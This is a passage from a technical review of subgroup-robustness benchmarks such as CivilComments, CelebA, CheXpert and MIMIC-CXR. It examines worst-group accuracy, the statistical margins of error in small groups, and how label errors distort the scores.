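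Suppressing artefacts improved ClinicalBERT's predictions, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, which suggests that the choice of features mattered. But the improvement isn't evidence that the model had been relying on a shortcut. The test notes come from the same hospital as the training notes, so a model that ignored a template linked to death should do slightly worse on them. The gain looks more like the result of removing distracting detail. To show that CAST protects against shortcuts, researchers would have to test it on notes where the link between the template and death is different.

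The filter may also have missed some artefacts. In one version of the model, a feature labelled "discharge mentions" was among those that most reduced the predicted risk of death, along with features for walking independently. Mu and Chen acknowledge that some suppressed features could carry valid clinical information or be related to demographics, and leave tests on separate groups of patients to future work.

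### What a benchmark for documentation habits would need

None of these studies evaluates a model on groups defined by a documentation artefact. MIMICNotes defines its groups by sex. The experiments on BEE and CAST examine artefacts but don't report worst-group accuracy for them on clinical notes.

Such a benchmark would be easier to label than one for chest drains, because a program can find a heading or stock phrase by searching the text. Choosing an artefact unrelated to the patient's condition is harder. A cardiac unit's template predicts heart disease because the unit treats heart patients, and a palliative care heading is a real sign that death is near. Clinicians would therefore have to review the candidate artefacts. The label should also come from outside the notes, as a record of death does, so that editing the text can't change the correct answer.

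Natural groups could be very small. If 5% of patients in a test set the size of MIMICNotes had a certain template in their notes, only about 30 of them would have died. Researchers could avoid this by making two versions of every test note, one with the template and one without. Each version of the test set would include all of the roughly 610 patients who died, and any difference in accuracy would come from the template, not the patients. The notes would have to be kept as full text so that language models could read the words in order.

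Paired notes would show whether a template affects a model's predictions, but not how much harm this does when a hospital changes its templates. To measure that, researchers could train on notes from before such a change and test on later ones, although patients and treatments would also have changed in the meantime. They would also need notes from a second hospital, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from the same hospital in Boston and the Columbia notes that Adam and colleagues used are private.

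## How do benchmarks built on comments and faces compare?

Researchers often test the same training methods on clinical data, online comments (CivilComments) and celebrity photographs (CelebA). The social datasets are easier to inspect. Yang and colleagues print sample comments and faces, but MIMIC's data agreement bars them from printing samples of its notes and X-rays.

### CivilComments

In CivilComments, a model must decide whether a comment on an online article is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. SubpopBench takes its split from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions. The *WILDS* version has about 448,000 comments and keeps each article's comments in the same part of the split.

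At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the label is their majority vote. A comment that six out of ten raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten found toxic. Crowdworkers also voted on which identities each comment mentions. *WILDS* uses eight identities, some of which combine smaller ones. "Other religions", for example, includes Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist. Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, each with at least 500 test comments.

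Unlike the groups in Waterbirds or CheXpert, these groups overlap. One comment in the dataset asks, "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" It is labeled non-toxic, so it belongs to two groups, non-toxic comments that mention Black people and non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. If a model flags it as toxic, the model's accuracy drops in both groups. A comment that mentions no identity belongs to no group, so it can't affect WGA.

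The table gives the sizes of the test groups. The accuracies are for GroupDRO with the two labels as its groups.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Accuracy, non-toxic | Accuracy, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
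| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the model flags harmless comments about it. Ranking the identities by either rate gives the same order, except that "male" and "other religions" are swapped. The model seems to treat the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity, much as a model could treat youth as evidence of a healthy X-ray. Harder comments alone wouldn't explain the pattern, because they should also lower accuracy on toxic comments, and that accuracy is highest for the two identities at the top of the ranking.

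The worst group can be toxic comments for one model and non-toxic comments for another. With ordinary training, the *WILDS* model had an average accuracy of 92.2% but did badly on toxic comments, correctly classifying only 57.4% of those that mention other religions. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the lowest accuracy was 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. Models that lean towards "toxic" will fail different people from those that lean towards "non-toxic", and worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show which people a model fails.

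### Versions of CivilComments

Papers that report a WGA for CivilComments don't all use the same groups. *ProME* (2026), which proposes a training method, uses the standard 16. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses only whether a comment mentions any identity, which makes four groups and hides differences between identities, as the value "Other" does for race in the X-ray benchmarks. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses mentions of Black and White people, and varies whether both appear in the same comment. Its toxic comments about Black people never mention White people in training but always do in the test, so the content of a group changes between the two as well as its size.

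SubpopBench keeps the 16 groups but appears to drop comments that mention no identity and to count every other comment once for each identity it mentions, so the bicycle comment would count twice. Its test set has 71,854 entries, exactly the sum of the 16 group sizes in *WILDS*, while the full *WILDS* test set has 133,782 comments. These differences change the average accuracy and the training data, but not the accuracy within any group.

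### Who decides what is toxic?

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested whether the label depends on the rater. They recruited three pools of American raters, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither. All three pools rated the same comments from Civil Comments, many of which referred to these identities. The rater's identity had a statistically significant effect on ratings of identity-related comments.

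A statistically significant effect can still be small, and the study's screening of raters may have reduced it. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 50 practice questions, though these left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study. Earlier work that Goyal and colleagues describe also found that White and non-White raters judged tweets differently, especially on topics such as police brutality, and that women gave Wikipedia comments lower toxicity ratings on average than men did.

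A majority vote removes this disagreement from the data. If most raters come from outside a community, the label mainly records how outsiders read comments about it. *WILDS* also raises the possibility that raters disagree more about comments that mention some identities than others, which would lower even the best model's scores on those comments. It couldn't estimate how well a model could do on each identity, because comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

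### CelebA

CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each with 40 true-or-false attributes. The benchmark uses "Blond Hair" as the label and "Male" as the attribute. The published proportions imply that the largest of the four training groups, with 71,629 images, is women without blond hair, and the smallest, with 1,387, is blond men. The other two groups are about 67,000 men without blond hair and 23,000 blond women. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

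Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) examined CelebA's annotations in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. CelebA's creators say only that a professional labelling company made the annotations. When two people independently labelled 1,000 of the images, they disagreed about blond hair in 101 and about "Male" in 23. The 101 disagreements are a lot, because only about 150 of those images would show blond hair at the dataset's usual rate. *MAAD-Face* (2020) put the accuracy of CelebA's annotations across all 40 attributes at 85%, judged against human evaluators.

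Even a low error rate in the "Male" label could mean that many of the "blond men" are women. Wu and colleagues estimated that the label is wrong for 4.2% of the images marked male and 0.18% of the rest. At that rate, about 2,900 of the roughly 68,000 "men" in the training set would be women. If 24% of those women were blond, they would make up about half of the "blond men" group, or 700 of 1,387 images.

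That figure is probably too high. It rests on 21 errors in a sample of 500, and other evidence from the same study suggests fewer mistakes. Only 12 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate pictures had contradictory values for "Male", whereas independent errors at the estimated rates would produce nearly 190. But the company may have given all pictures of one person the same value, in which case duplicates would match even when the value was wrong. Checking the 1,387 pictures would resolve the question.

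### Should researchers use CelebA?

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) argue that CelebA "should not be used for benchmarking". The dataset links hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned, and they think this reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

Their objection is about harm, since CelebA did well on all three of their tests of whether a benchmark measures what it should. They object to sorting every face into one of two genders by its appearance, which the benchmark has to do even though it gives a low score to a model that relies on the stereotype that blond people are women.

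Other datasets could serve many of the same purposes as CelebA. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that has urban and rural backgrounds and contains no people, and found that the spurious correlation made the task as hard as in the original. CelebA is still commonly used, including in the 2026 papers *ProME*, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*.

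### Differences from the clinical benchmarks

| Benchmark | Attribute | Who assigned it | Label | Can the label be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Identity mentioned in the text | Crowdworkers | Toxicity | No, it is a judgement |
| CelebA | Sex of the person pictured | Labelling company | Blond hair | Only by looking again |
| CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | Race and sex of the patient | Patients and hospital staff | "No Finding" | Partly, by further examination |
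| MIMICNotes | Sex of the patient | Hospital staff | Death in hospital | Yes |

In CivilComments, the attribute records which groups a comment mentions, not who wrote it. *WILDS* does not cover how models treat comments written by Black people. Earlier studies found that a widely used toxicity detector gave higher toxicity scores to comments in African American English, and a model could have this fault and still get a high WGA on CivilComments. In the X-ray benchmarks, by contrast, the group consists of the patients whom the errors would harm.

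An attribute in the content is also easier to test. Researchers can replace "Black" with "White" in a comment and see whether the prediction changes, just as they can add a stock phrase to a clinical note. They can't do this with a patient's race in an X-ray, because nobody knows which features reveal it. Chest drains are closer to the CivilComments case, since they are visible in the image.

The labels also differ in how well they can be checked. Death in hospital is a matter of record. "No Finding" is less certain, but a CT scan or a later diagnosis can reveal something missed on the X-ray. Toxicity is decided by a majority of raters, and no further test can show that the majority was wrong.

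### Which results carry over?

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared many methods on both kinds of data. Their own method, MARLA, doesn't need attributes:

1. Train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data.
2. Give more weight to those examples in the other 20% to which the model assigns a low probability of the correct label.
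3. Find the few directions in the model's features along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a small correction to the model's output that uses only those directions.

The table shows WGA when researchers choose models without any attributes. GSR is an exception, since it uses validation examples with group labels.

| Method | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6% | 63.2% | 41.7% |
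| JTT | 48.3% | 51.0% | 60.4% |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 69.6% | 67.8% | 74.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 73.7% | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Evidential Alignment | 65.7% | 48.4% | 74.5% |
| GSR | 39.6% | 60.0% | 76.2% |
| MARLA | 82.8% | 71.6% | 75.3% |

Retraining the last layer on balanced classes helped on all three datasets, though DFR's gain on CivilComments was small. Individual methods' scores are less consistent across datasets. GSR had the highest score on CheXpert and the lowest on CelebA, 18 points below ERM. JTT did worse than ERM on CelebA and CivilComments but much better on CheXpert. MARLA's nine-point lead over DFR on CelebA disappeared on CheXpert, where five quite different methods scored within two points of each other.

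The CivilComments column probably mixes two versions of the dataset. ERM's average accuracy is 85.4% in this comparison, which fits the SubpopBench version, and 92.3% in another that Gourabathina and colleagues report, which fits the *WILDS* version. MARLA's average of 91.4% suggests that it was tested on the *WILDS* version. ERM's WGA in the second comparison is only 48.0%, so MARLA's true gain over ERM may be much larger than the eight points in the table.

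Knowing the attributes also helps more on some datasets than on others. Without them, the best WGA in SubpopBench's main results was 74.1% on CelebA, 68.6% on CivilComments and 75.8% on CheXpert. Bell and colleagues, who used attributes at least to select their models, reached 87.8%, 72.5% and 75.1%. Knowing the attributes thus seems to add about 14 points on CelebA, four on CivilComments and none on CheXpert. The datasets' Cramér's V values follow the same order, as one would expect, although the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

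A method can therefore succeed on CelebA by correcting for a strong correlation with sex, an ability that CheXpert doesn't test when grouped by race and sex. Such a method may be more useful on X-rays where the diagnosis is strongly correlated with chest drains or the hospital. On MIMIC-CXR, no method in SubpopBench's main results beat ERM by more than 0.1 points, although some gained more than ten points on CelebA.

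## How far can a score from a small group be trusted?

A group's accuracy on a test set is an estimate of the model's accuracy on all such patients at the same hospital. Another random selection of test images would give a somewhat different figure. If the true accuracy is p and the group has n independent test images, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

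About 95% of test sets give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For 100 images and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 points, so the margin is 8.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

### Test counts and published spreads

Yang and colleagues give training counts for SubpopBench's smallest groups. The table below estimates the test counts from the training shares, since a random split should keep roughly the same proportions. For CheXpert, the true test count could vary by chance from about 80 to 120. The table's scores are the highest in the benchmark's main results, and its margins assume that the smallest group is also the worst-scoring one.

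| Dataset | Test cases in smallest group (estimate) | Highest WGA | 95% margin | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite | 68 | 61.8% | ±11.6 | 0.1 |
| CheXpert | 101 | 75.8% | ±8.4 | 0.3 |
| MIMICNotes | 270 | 84.0% | ±4.4 | 0.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 923 | 68.7% | ±3.0 | 0.4 |

The published standard deviations are much smaller than the margins of error because the three training runs behind each score use the same test images. They measure how much the score depends on chance in training, but not how much it would change with other test patients, and training with more seeds wouldn't measure that either.

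The worst group may not always be the smallest one. In a group of 101 images, each image changes accuracy by about one percentage point, so three runs would have either identical accuracies or a standard deviation of at least about 0.5 points. The published standard deviation is 0.3, so in some runs the lowest accuracy probably came from a larger group. A larger group would have a smaller margin of error, but even with 1,000 images the standard error would be 1.4 points, more than four times the published standard deviation.

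### Why the lowest score is too low

For a group chosen in advance, the measured accuracy is right on average. The lowest of several measured accuracies is not, because a group is more likely to come last if it was unlucky. Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of 75% in each of twelve groups, and that each group has 100 test images. The expected minimum is about 1.63 standard errors below the true value:

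75 − 1.63 × 4.33 ≈ 68%.

The model would appear to fail one group by seven points although it treats all twelve alike.

The bias grows as the groups become smaller and more numerous. Splitting the same 1,200 images further into five age bands could produce sixty groups of 20, and the expected minimum would then be about 51%. WGA scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable, and dividing the data more finely can lower the score without revealing any new failure.

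The bias is small when one group is clearly worse than the rest. If a large group of 1,000 images has a true accuracy of 70% and a small group of 100 has 75%, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average 69.7%, close to the true minimum of 70%. But the small group would still score lower in about one test set in seven, and researchers would then try to fix the wrong problem.

### Several X-rays from one patient

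The formula for the standard error assumes independent images, but a model that misreads one X-ray of a patient is likely to misread the next one too. If each patient has m images in the group and the correlation between errors on the same patient's images is ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

The test data in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) contain about four images per patient for MIMIC-CXR (44,636 images from 11,179 patients) and three for CheXpert (29,318 from 9,810). With three images per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between them, 100 images give as much information as 50 independent ones. The margin of error at 75% accuracy then grows from 8.5 to 12 percentage points.

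The loss is probably smaller in SubpopBench, which seems to split the data by image. If a CheXpert patient has four images and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is also there is only about 39%.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) uses one front-view image per patient, which reduces MIMIC-CXR from 377,110 images to 41,168. It keeps the image with the most disease labels, which also changes the mix of cases. The test set aims for 35 positive cases of each disease in each of four racial groups. At 75% accuracy, a score from 35 cases has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Removing repeated images makes the formula for this margin valid, but the margin stays wide because each group has so few positive cases.

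### Comparing two methods

Two methods can differ reliably even if their separate intervals overlap, because researchers test them on the same images. An image that both methods classify correctly, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between their accuracies. Only the images on which they disagree count. Take an invented group of 100 images:

| | Method B right | Method B wrong |
|---|---|---|
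| Method A right | 68 | 7 |
| Method A wrong | 3 | 22 |

Method A is right on 75 images and method B on 71. If b and c are the two counts of disagreement, here 7 and 3, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 3.1 points. The difference is therefore 4 points with a margin of 6.1. Had the two methods been tested on separate sets of 100 images, the margin would have been 12.3. A lead of four points is still inconclusive here. With ten disagreements, method A would have to win nine for an exact test to reach the usual 5% level.

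On CheXpert, GroupDRO's WGA of 74.7% is so far above ERM's 41.7% that no such calculation is needed. But eight methods score between 73.7% and 75.8%, a range equal to about two images in the smallest group. A paired comparison might separate some of them, but it requires each model's prediction for each image, which the published means and standard deviations don't provide. The calculation is also more complicated if two methods have different worst groups, because their WGA scores then come from different images.

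### Validation groups are smaller still

In all four clinical datasets, the validation set is smaller than the test set. CheXpert's smallest group has about 67 validation images, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of 10 points. CXRMultisite's smallest group has about 34, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of more than 16 points.

Picking the best of many models biases the validation score upward, just as picking the worst group biases it downward. The standard error for 67 images is 5.3 points. If 16 equally good models had independent errors of that size, the winner would score about nine points too high. The real excess is smaller because all 16 models are evaluated on the same images, but a separate test set is still essential.

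A coarser score, such as SubpopBench's default of the lowest accuracy on either label, can be a better guide. CheXpert has about 2,200 validation images with "No Finding", so the margin of error at 75% accuracy is under two points. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules with the ideal of stopping at the best test WGA. Stopping at the highest worst-label accuracy gave a WGA 0.4 points below the ideal on CheXpert, 0.9 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.1 on MIMICNotes. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a WGA 30.9 points below the ideal on CheXpert. On CelebA, however, where the attribute is strongly correlated with the label, the worst-label rule gave a WGA 5.0 points below the ideal.

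Some published splits have very small validation groups. In the MIMIC-CXR split used in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), the validation set includes only two Asian men and 12 Asian women, compared with 133 and 166 in the test set. One error would change the validation accuracy for Asian men by 50 percentage points.

### Choosing a model with two images per group

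*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) examined what happens when validation groups are this small. It compared five methods for correcting models that rely on a shortcut, including GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. The data were artificial squares, two CelebA face tasks, tissue slides from two hospitals, and microscope images of ovarian follicles.

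Each dataset except the follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images. Each version of a dataset had one or two minority groups, and the researchers selected the images so that each of these groups had eight for training and two for validation. The test sets were much larger, with at least 165 images in every group, so the researchers could use them to check whether the model chosen with the validation set was good.

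For four of the five methods, Delzer and Bender chose the model with the highest average of the four group accuracies. The accuracy of a group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average by 12.5 points. A model that guesses on two minority groups of this size gets all four images right one time in 16, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% does so only 41% of the time. A long search through poor settings will therefore probably find some that look perfect on these groups.

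In the experiments, validation scores consistently overstated test scores for the corrected models. Choosing a model by its validation score still gave good results on the squares, where two examples represent a group fairly well, but on faces it sometimes led to the wrong choice. One method, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut's direction from the features at a chosen layer of the network. On one version of the blond-hair task, its validation score was highest at layer 1, but its test score was highest at layer 6.

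Errors in the attribute labels made model selection worse. Another method, RR-ClArC, penalises a network for responding to the shortcut. On a smiling task, it reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% with correct attribute labels and 57.0% with labels from an automatic program. The experiment with automatic labels had also produced a model that would have done about as well as the one chosen with correct labels. It was among the 20 with the highest validation scores, but the researchers chose a different model based on the validation images.

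GroupDRO even did better with the program's labels than with the correct ones on the squares (64.2% versus 61.3%) and on the smiling task (59.6% versus 56.3%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the validation groups that had only two images.

The follicle data had more minority images for training and validation, but the test set was small. One P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, and a nearly identical one that was not selected during validation scored 81.1%. The smallest test group probably had about 12 images, so misclassifying one image would lower the average by two points. The difference between the models is therefore weak evidence that the wrong one was selected.

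CFKD, which had the best average group accuracy in six of nine comparisons, didn't use group accuracies for selection. It creates altered copies of images and adds some of them to the training data after an expert has checked their labels. In these experiments, the expert was a second model trained on balanced data. CFKD thus avoided the two-image problem, but it also used information that the other methods lacked.

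### Intervals that work in small groups

The simplest remedy is to publish an interval with each group's accuracy, but the standard formula fails in very small groups. If a model is right on both of two images, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true accuracy instead of the measured one. For a measured accuracy p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

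[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval for two correct answers out of two runs from 34% to 100%. For 75 correct answers out of 100, it runs from 65.7% to 82.5%, close to the standard interval of 66.5% to 83.5%.

The choice of interval matters most when accuracy is high. With ten images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard interval contains the true value only 65% of the time, because 35% of samples produce a perfect score, for which the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval contains the true value 93% of the time.

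*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a free software toolbox for medical imaging that provides Wilson intervals. Users can set a minimum group size, which prevents extreme results from a handful of patients but also removes the rarest patients from the report. *meval* also tests whether a group differs from patients with the opposite attributes and corrects for the number of tests. With twelve groups, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to count as significant at the 5% level.

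Sutariya and Petersen tried the toolbox on 1,757 MIMIC-CXR test images, one per patient. They found a significant difference between racial groups in specificity for "No Finding", the share of patients with a finding whom the model correctly identifies as having one. A modest test set can therefore be enough to detect a large gap.

### Simulations with clinical subgroups

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) used simulations to test standard 95% intervals for an index that combines a subgroup's death rate with the difference in AUROC between two models. The intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with ten patients, 92.9% with 25 and 94.5% with 50. With 100 or more patients, coverage was between 94.3% and 95.6%, which is indistinguishable from 95% with 1,000 simulations per size. These figures don't apply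 directly to WGA, because the standard interval for an accuracy can perform much worse, as the example with ten images shows.

False alarms were a bigger problem. With 25 patients and no true difference between the two models, the procedure detected a difference in 60.6% of simulations, about twice the 29.2% that the large-sample formula predicted. The index uses the absolute difference, so when there is no true difference, random variation can only increase it. The same kind of bias lowers the minimum over groups. The formula became reasonably accurate at about 200 patients.

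Adu Bonsu also applied the framework to real intensive-care data, with about 50,000 patients in the test set. Three quarters of the subgroups defined by one attribute were large enough for a reliable test, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, but the group's 581 patients were too few to confirm it. The ranking of subgroups on the test data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking on the validation data, but the validation ranking left out the death rate, so chance may not explain all of the disagreement.

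### Resampling patients

A patient-level bootstrap handles repeated images and paired comparisons together:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Keep all the images of each patient drawn.
2. Recompute the accuracy of both methods in every group, and take each method's WGA.
3. Record the difference between the two WGA scores.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or so, and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

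The procedure doesn't need a formula for correlated errors, and it works even when the two methods have different worst groups. Adu Bonsu used 2,000 patient-level resamples for a related purpose, to correct for testing many overlapping subgroups.

Bootstrapping a single WGA score needs more care because resampling adds noise to accuracies that are already noisy. In the example with twelve equal groups, the measured minimum averages 68%, but the minimum in the resamples averages about 65%. Adding the three-point difference back to the measured minimum gives 71%, which is still four points below the true value of 75%. A cleaner solution is to find the worst group using half of the test patients and measure its accuracy on the other half. This removes the bias for the chosen group but doubles the variance.

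### Borrowing information from other groups

A group's accuracy will often resemble that of similar groups, so an estimate can combine the group's own result with theirs. Suppose a model is right on 65% of 100 images in one group and 75% of images overall, and true accuracies typically vary by 5 points between groups. The standard error of the group's result is 4.8 points. Weighting each result by its reliability gives the group's own result a weight of 5²/(5² + 4.8²) = 0.52, and the combined estimate is about 70%.

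Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) develop a more flexible version in *Model-based metrics*. They fit a statistical model to the classifier's scores, using each patient's label, demographic group and other characteristics. They then use the model to simulate many scores for each group, and calculate the AUROC or error rates from those.

The method was tested on a simulated heart-risk task with five million people and on 96,229 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. Both tests compared performance estimates from a small sample with the result for the full data. In all six versions of the heart-risk task, at least one of the proposed models was more accurate than the plain estimates, and the gains were largest for the smallest groups. The intervals were also narrower, but they contained the true value slightly less often than they should have.

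The wrong statistical model can make a score less accurate. When performance depended on combinations of attributes, a model that treated each attribute separately had a much higher error for AUROC than the plain estimate. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores and using the plain estimate if it does badly. This check is hardest in the smallest groups. A worst-group benchmark is meant to find the group that differs from the others, but borrowing information from other groups pulls that group's score towards theirs.

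Synthetic test data have a similar weakness. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the real test set and use it to create extra cases for small groups. On tabular data, this gave more accurate estimates than the real cases alone. For X-rays, the generator would have to accurately depict disease in rare patients after training on few real examples of them.

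### How many images would be enough?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. A fixed limit for acceptable gaps causes false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. With 100 images and a true accuracy near 75%, a test against a known reference value has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points. The test will often miss smaller gaps, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the model is fair to that group.

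At 75% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 290 independent images, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,800. CheXpert's smallest group has about 675 images across the training, validation and test sets. Even if all of them were in the test set, the margin would be 3.3 points, and the model would have no training examples from that group.

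## What do wrong labels do to the scores?

More test images would narrow these margins of error, but they wouldn't correct wrong labels. If an X-ray shows disease but is labelled "No Finding", a model's correct answer counts as an error, however many images the group contains.

### How the program labels a report

The CheXpert program labels each observation positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it. Irvin and colleagues designed its grammatical rules to check each mention first for expressions of uncertainty, then for negations, then for further kinds of uncertainty. Any mention that matches none of these rules counts as positive. Uncertainty has to be checked first in phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax", because the negation rules alone would treat "exclude pneumothorax" as a denial.

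For "No Finding", a blank has the same effect as a negative. An X-ray can still be labeled "No Finding" if the radiologist describes an abnormality in words that aren't on the program's phrase list, or in a part of the report that the program doesn't read. Johnson and colleagues took the labels for MIMIC-CXR from the radiologist's short summary, which 83% of the reports have, and used the detailed findings or the last section only when there was no summary. NegBio, the second program they used, relied on the same phrase list, so agreement between the two programs is little evidence that the list is complete.

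Counting unmatched mentions as positive can cause the opposite error. In a report that Rafferty and Rajan reproduce, the radiologist found "no definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the X-ray's label is "Pneumonia". Two other radiologists who looked at the image both chose "No Finding".

Researchers who predict a single disease, as in CXRMultisite, also have to decide how to treat uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training set, pneumonia is positive in 4,576 examinations and uncertain in 15,658, so counting uncertain labels as positive would more than quadruple the number of positives. No rule is clearly best. When Irvin and colleagues counted uncertain labels as positive instead of negative, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for atelectasis and fell from 0.93 to 0.90 for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. They measured this on only 200 examinations,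 so the differences are imprecise.

### How often is "No Finding" right?

Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists label 1,000 CheXpert reports by hand. The program's F1 score for recognising mentions was 0.77 for "No Finding" and at least 0.85 for each of the other 13 labels.

On MIMIC-CXR, the share of "No Finding" labels that are right depends heavily on which reports the researchers check. One radiologist labelled 687 reports for Johnson and colleagues, and only 38% of the program's "No Finding" labels were right. But the researchers had chosen reports with plenty of disease, so only 30 of the 687 had no findings. The program found 26 of those 30 and wrongly gave the label to about 42 of the other 657, or 6.4%. It gives the label to about a third of the whole collection, and if its error rates were the same there, about 87% of those labels would be right. That estimate may be too high,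 because the sample was rich in diseases that the program is designed to find.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) measured the error more directly in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, by sampling only MIMIC-CXR reports that already had the label. They took 1,200 reports, about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (White, Black or Other). A radiologist on their team read the text of each report, without the X-ray or any other information about the patient. The label was right for 64.1% of the reports, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points.

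Label quality did not differ significantly between the sexes, the ethnic groups or their combinations. However, with 200 reports per combination, two combinations would have to differ by more than nine points for a simple comparison to reach significance. Quality did differ significantly by age, and the labels were worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40.

Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists were more favourable to "No Finding", but not to the labels as a whole. They judged 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels, and agreed with only 49% to 59% of the labels overall. For "No Finding", they agreed with 85% and 80% of the labels on MIMIC-CXR, and with 85% and 75% on CheXpert. An 85% result from 20 images has a Wilson interval from 64% to 95%, so the two audits don't clearly conflict.

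The radiologists may also have applied different standards. In the pneumonia example, both radiologists chose "No Finding" even though the report also mentions overinflated lungs and old rib deformities. Someone reading only the text might well have chosen a different label.

Most of the errors seem to arise when the program reads the report, not when the radiologist reads the X-ray. At least one of Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists disputed the label for 70 of the 120 CheXpert images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist. The proportion was similar for MIMIC-CXR. But some X-rays are hard to read, and for about 20% of the images in each collection, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it.

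### What would a perfect reader score?

Suppose that 64.1% of the images in a "No Finding" group are truly clear. A perfect reader would call exactly those images clear and so score 64.1%. More generally, if a share q of the labels is right, a model's measured accuracy in the group is

q·s + (1 − q)·f,

where s is the share of truly clear images that the model calls clear, and f is the share of mislabelled images that it also calls clear. A perfect reader has s = 1 and f = 0. To score above q, a model has to miss disease in some of the mislabelled images.

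Label errors also shrink the differences between models. Suppose a new model calls ten percentage points more of the clear images clear, and ten points fewer of the mislabelled ones. With q = 0.641, the first improvement raises its measured accuracy by 6.4 points and the second lowers it by 3.6. The net gain is only 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error unless the group is very large.

The highest worst-group accuracy on MIMIC-CXR in SubpopBench is 68.7%, slightly above the perfect reader's 64.1%. A model could score about 68.7% by recognising 90% of the truly clear images and wrongly calling 30% of the mislabelled ones clear. A model trained on the program's labels may well do this, because it learns to call images clear when they show the kinds of abnormality that the program misses.

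The similarity of the two figures could still be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues sampled reports, and one report can cover several images. They checked only "No Finding" labels, but the worst group could be one with abnormal labels. They also sampled each combination of sex and ethnicity equally instead of in proportion to its size, though this probably matters little because label quality varied little between the combinations. If the 80% to 85% agreement in the smaller audit is closer to the truth, a perfect reader would score well above any of the models. Label errors could therefore explain anywhere from less than half to most of the shortfall from 100%.

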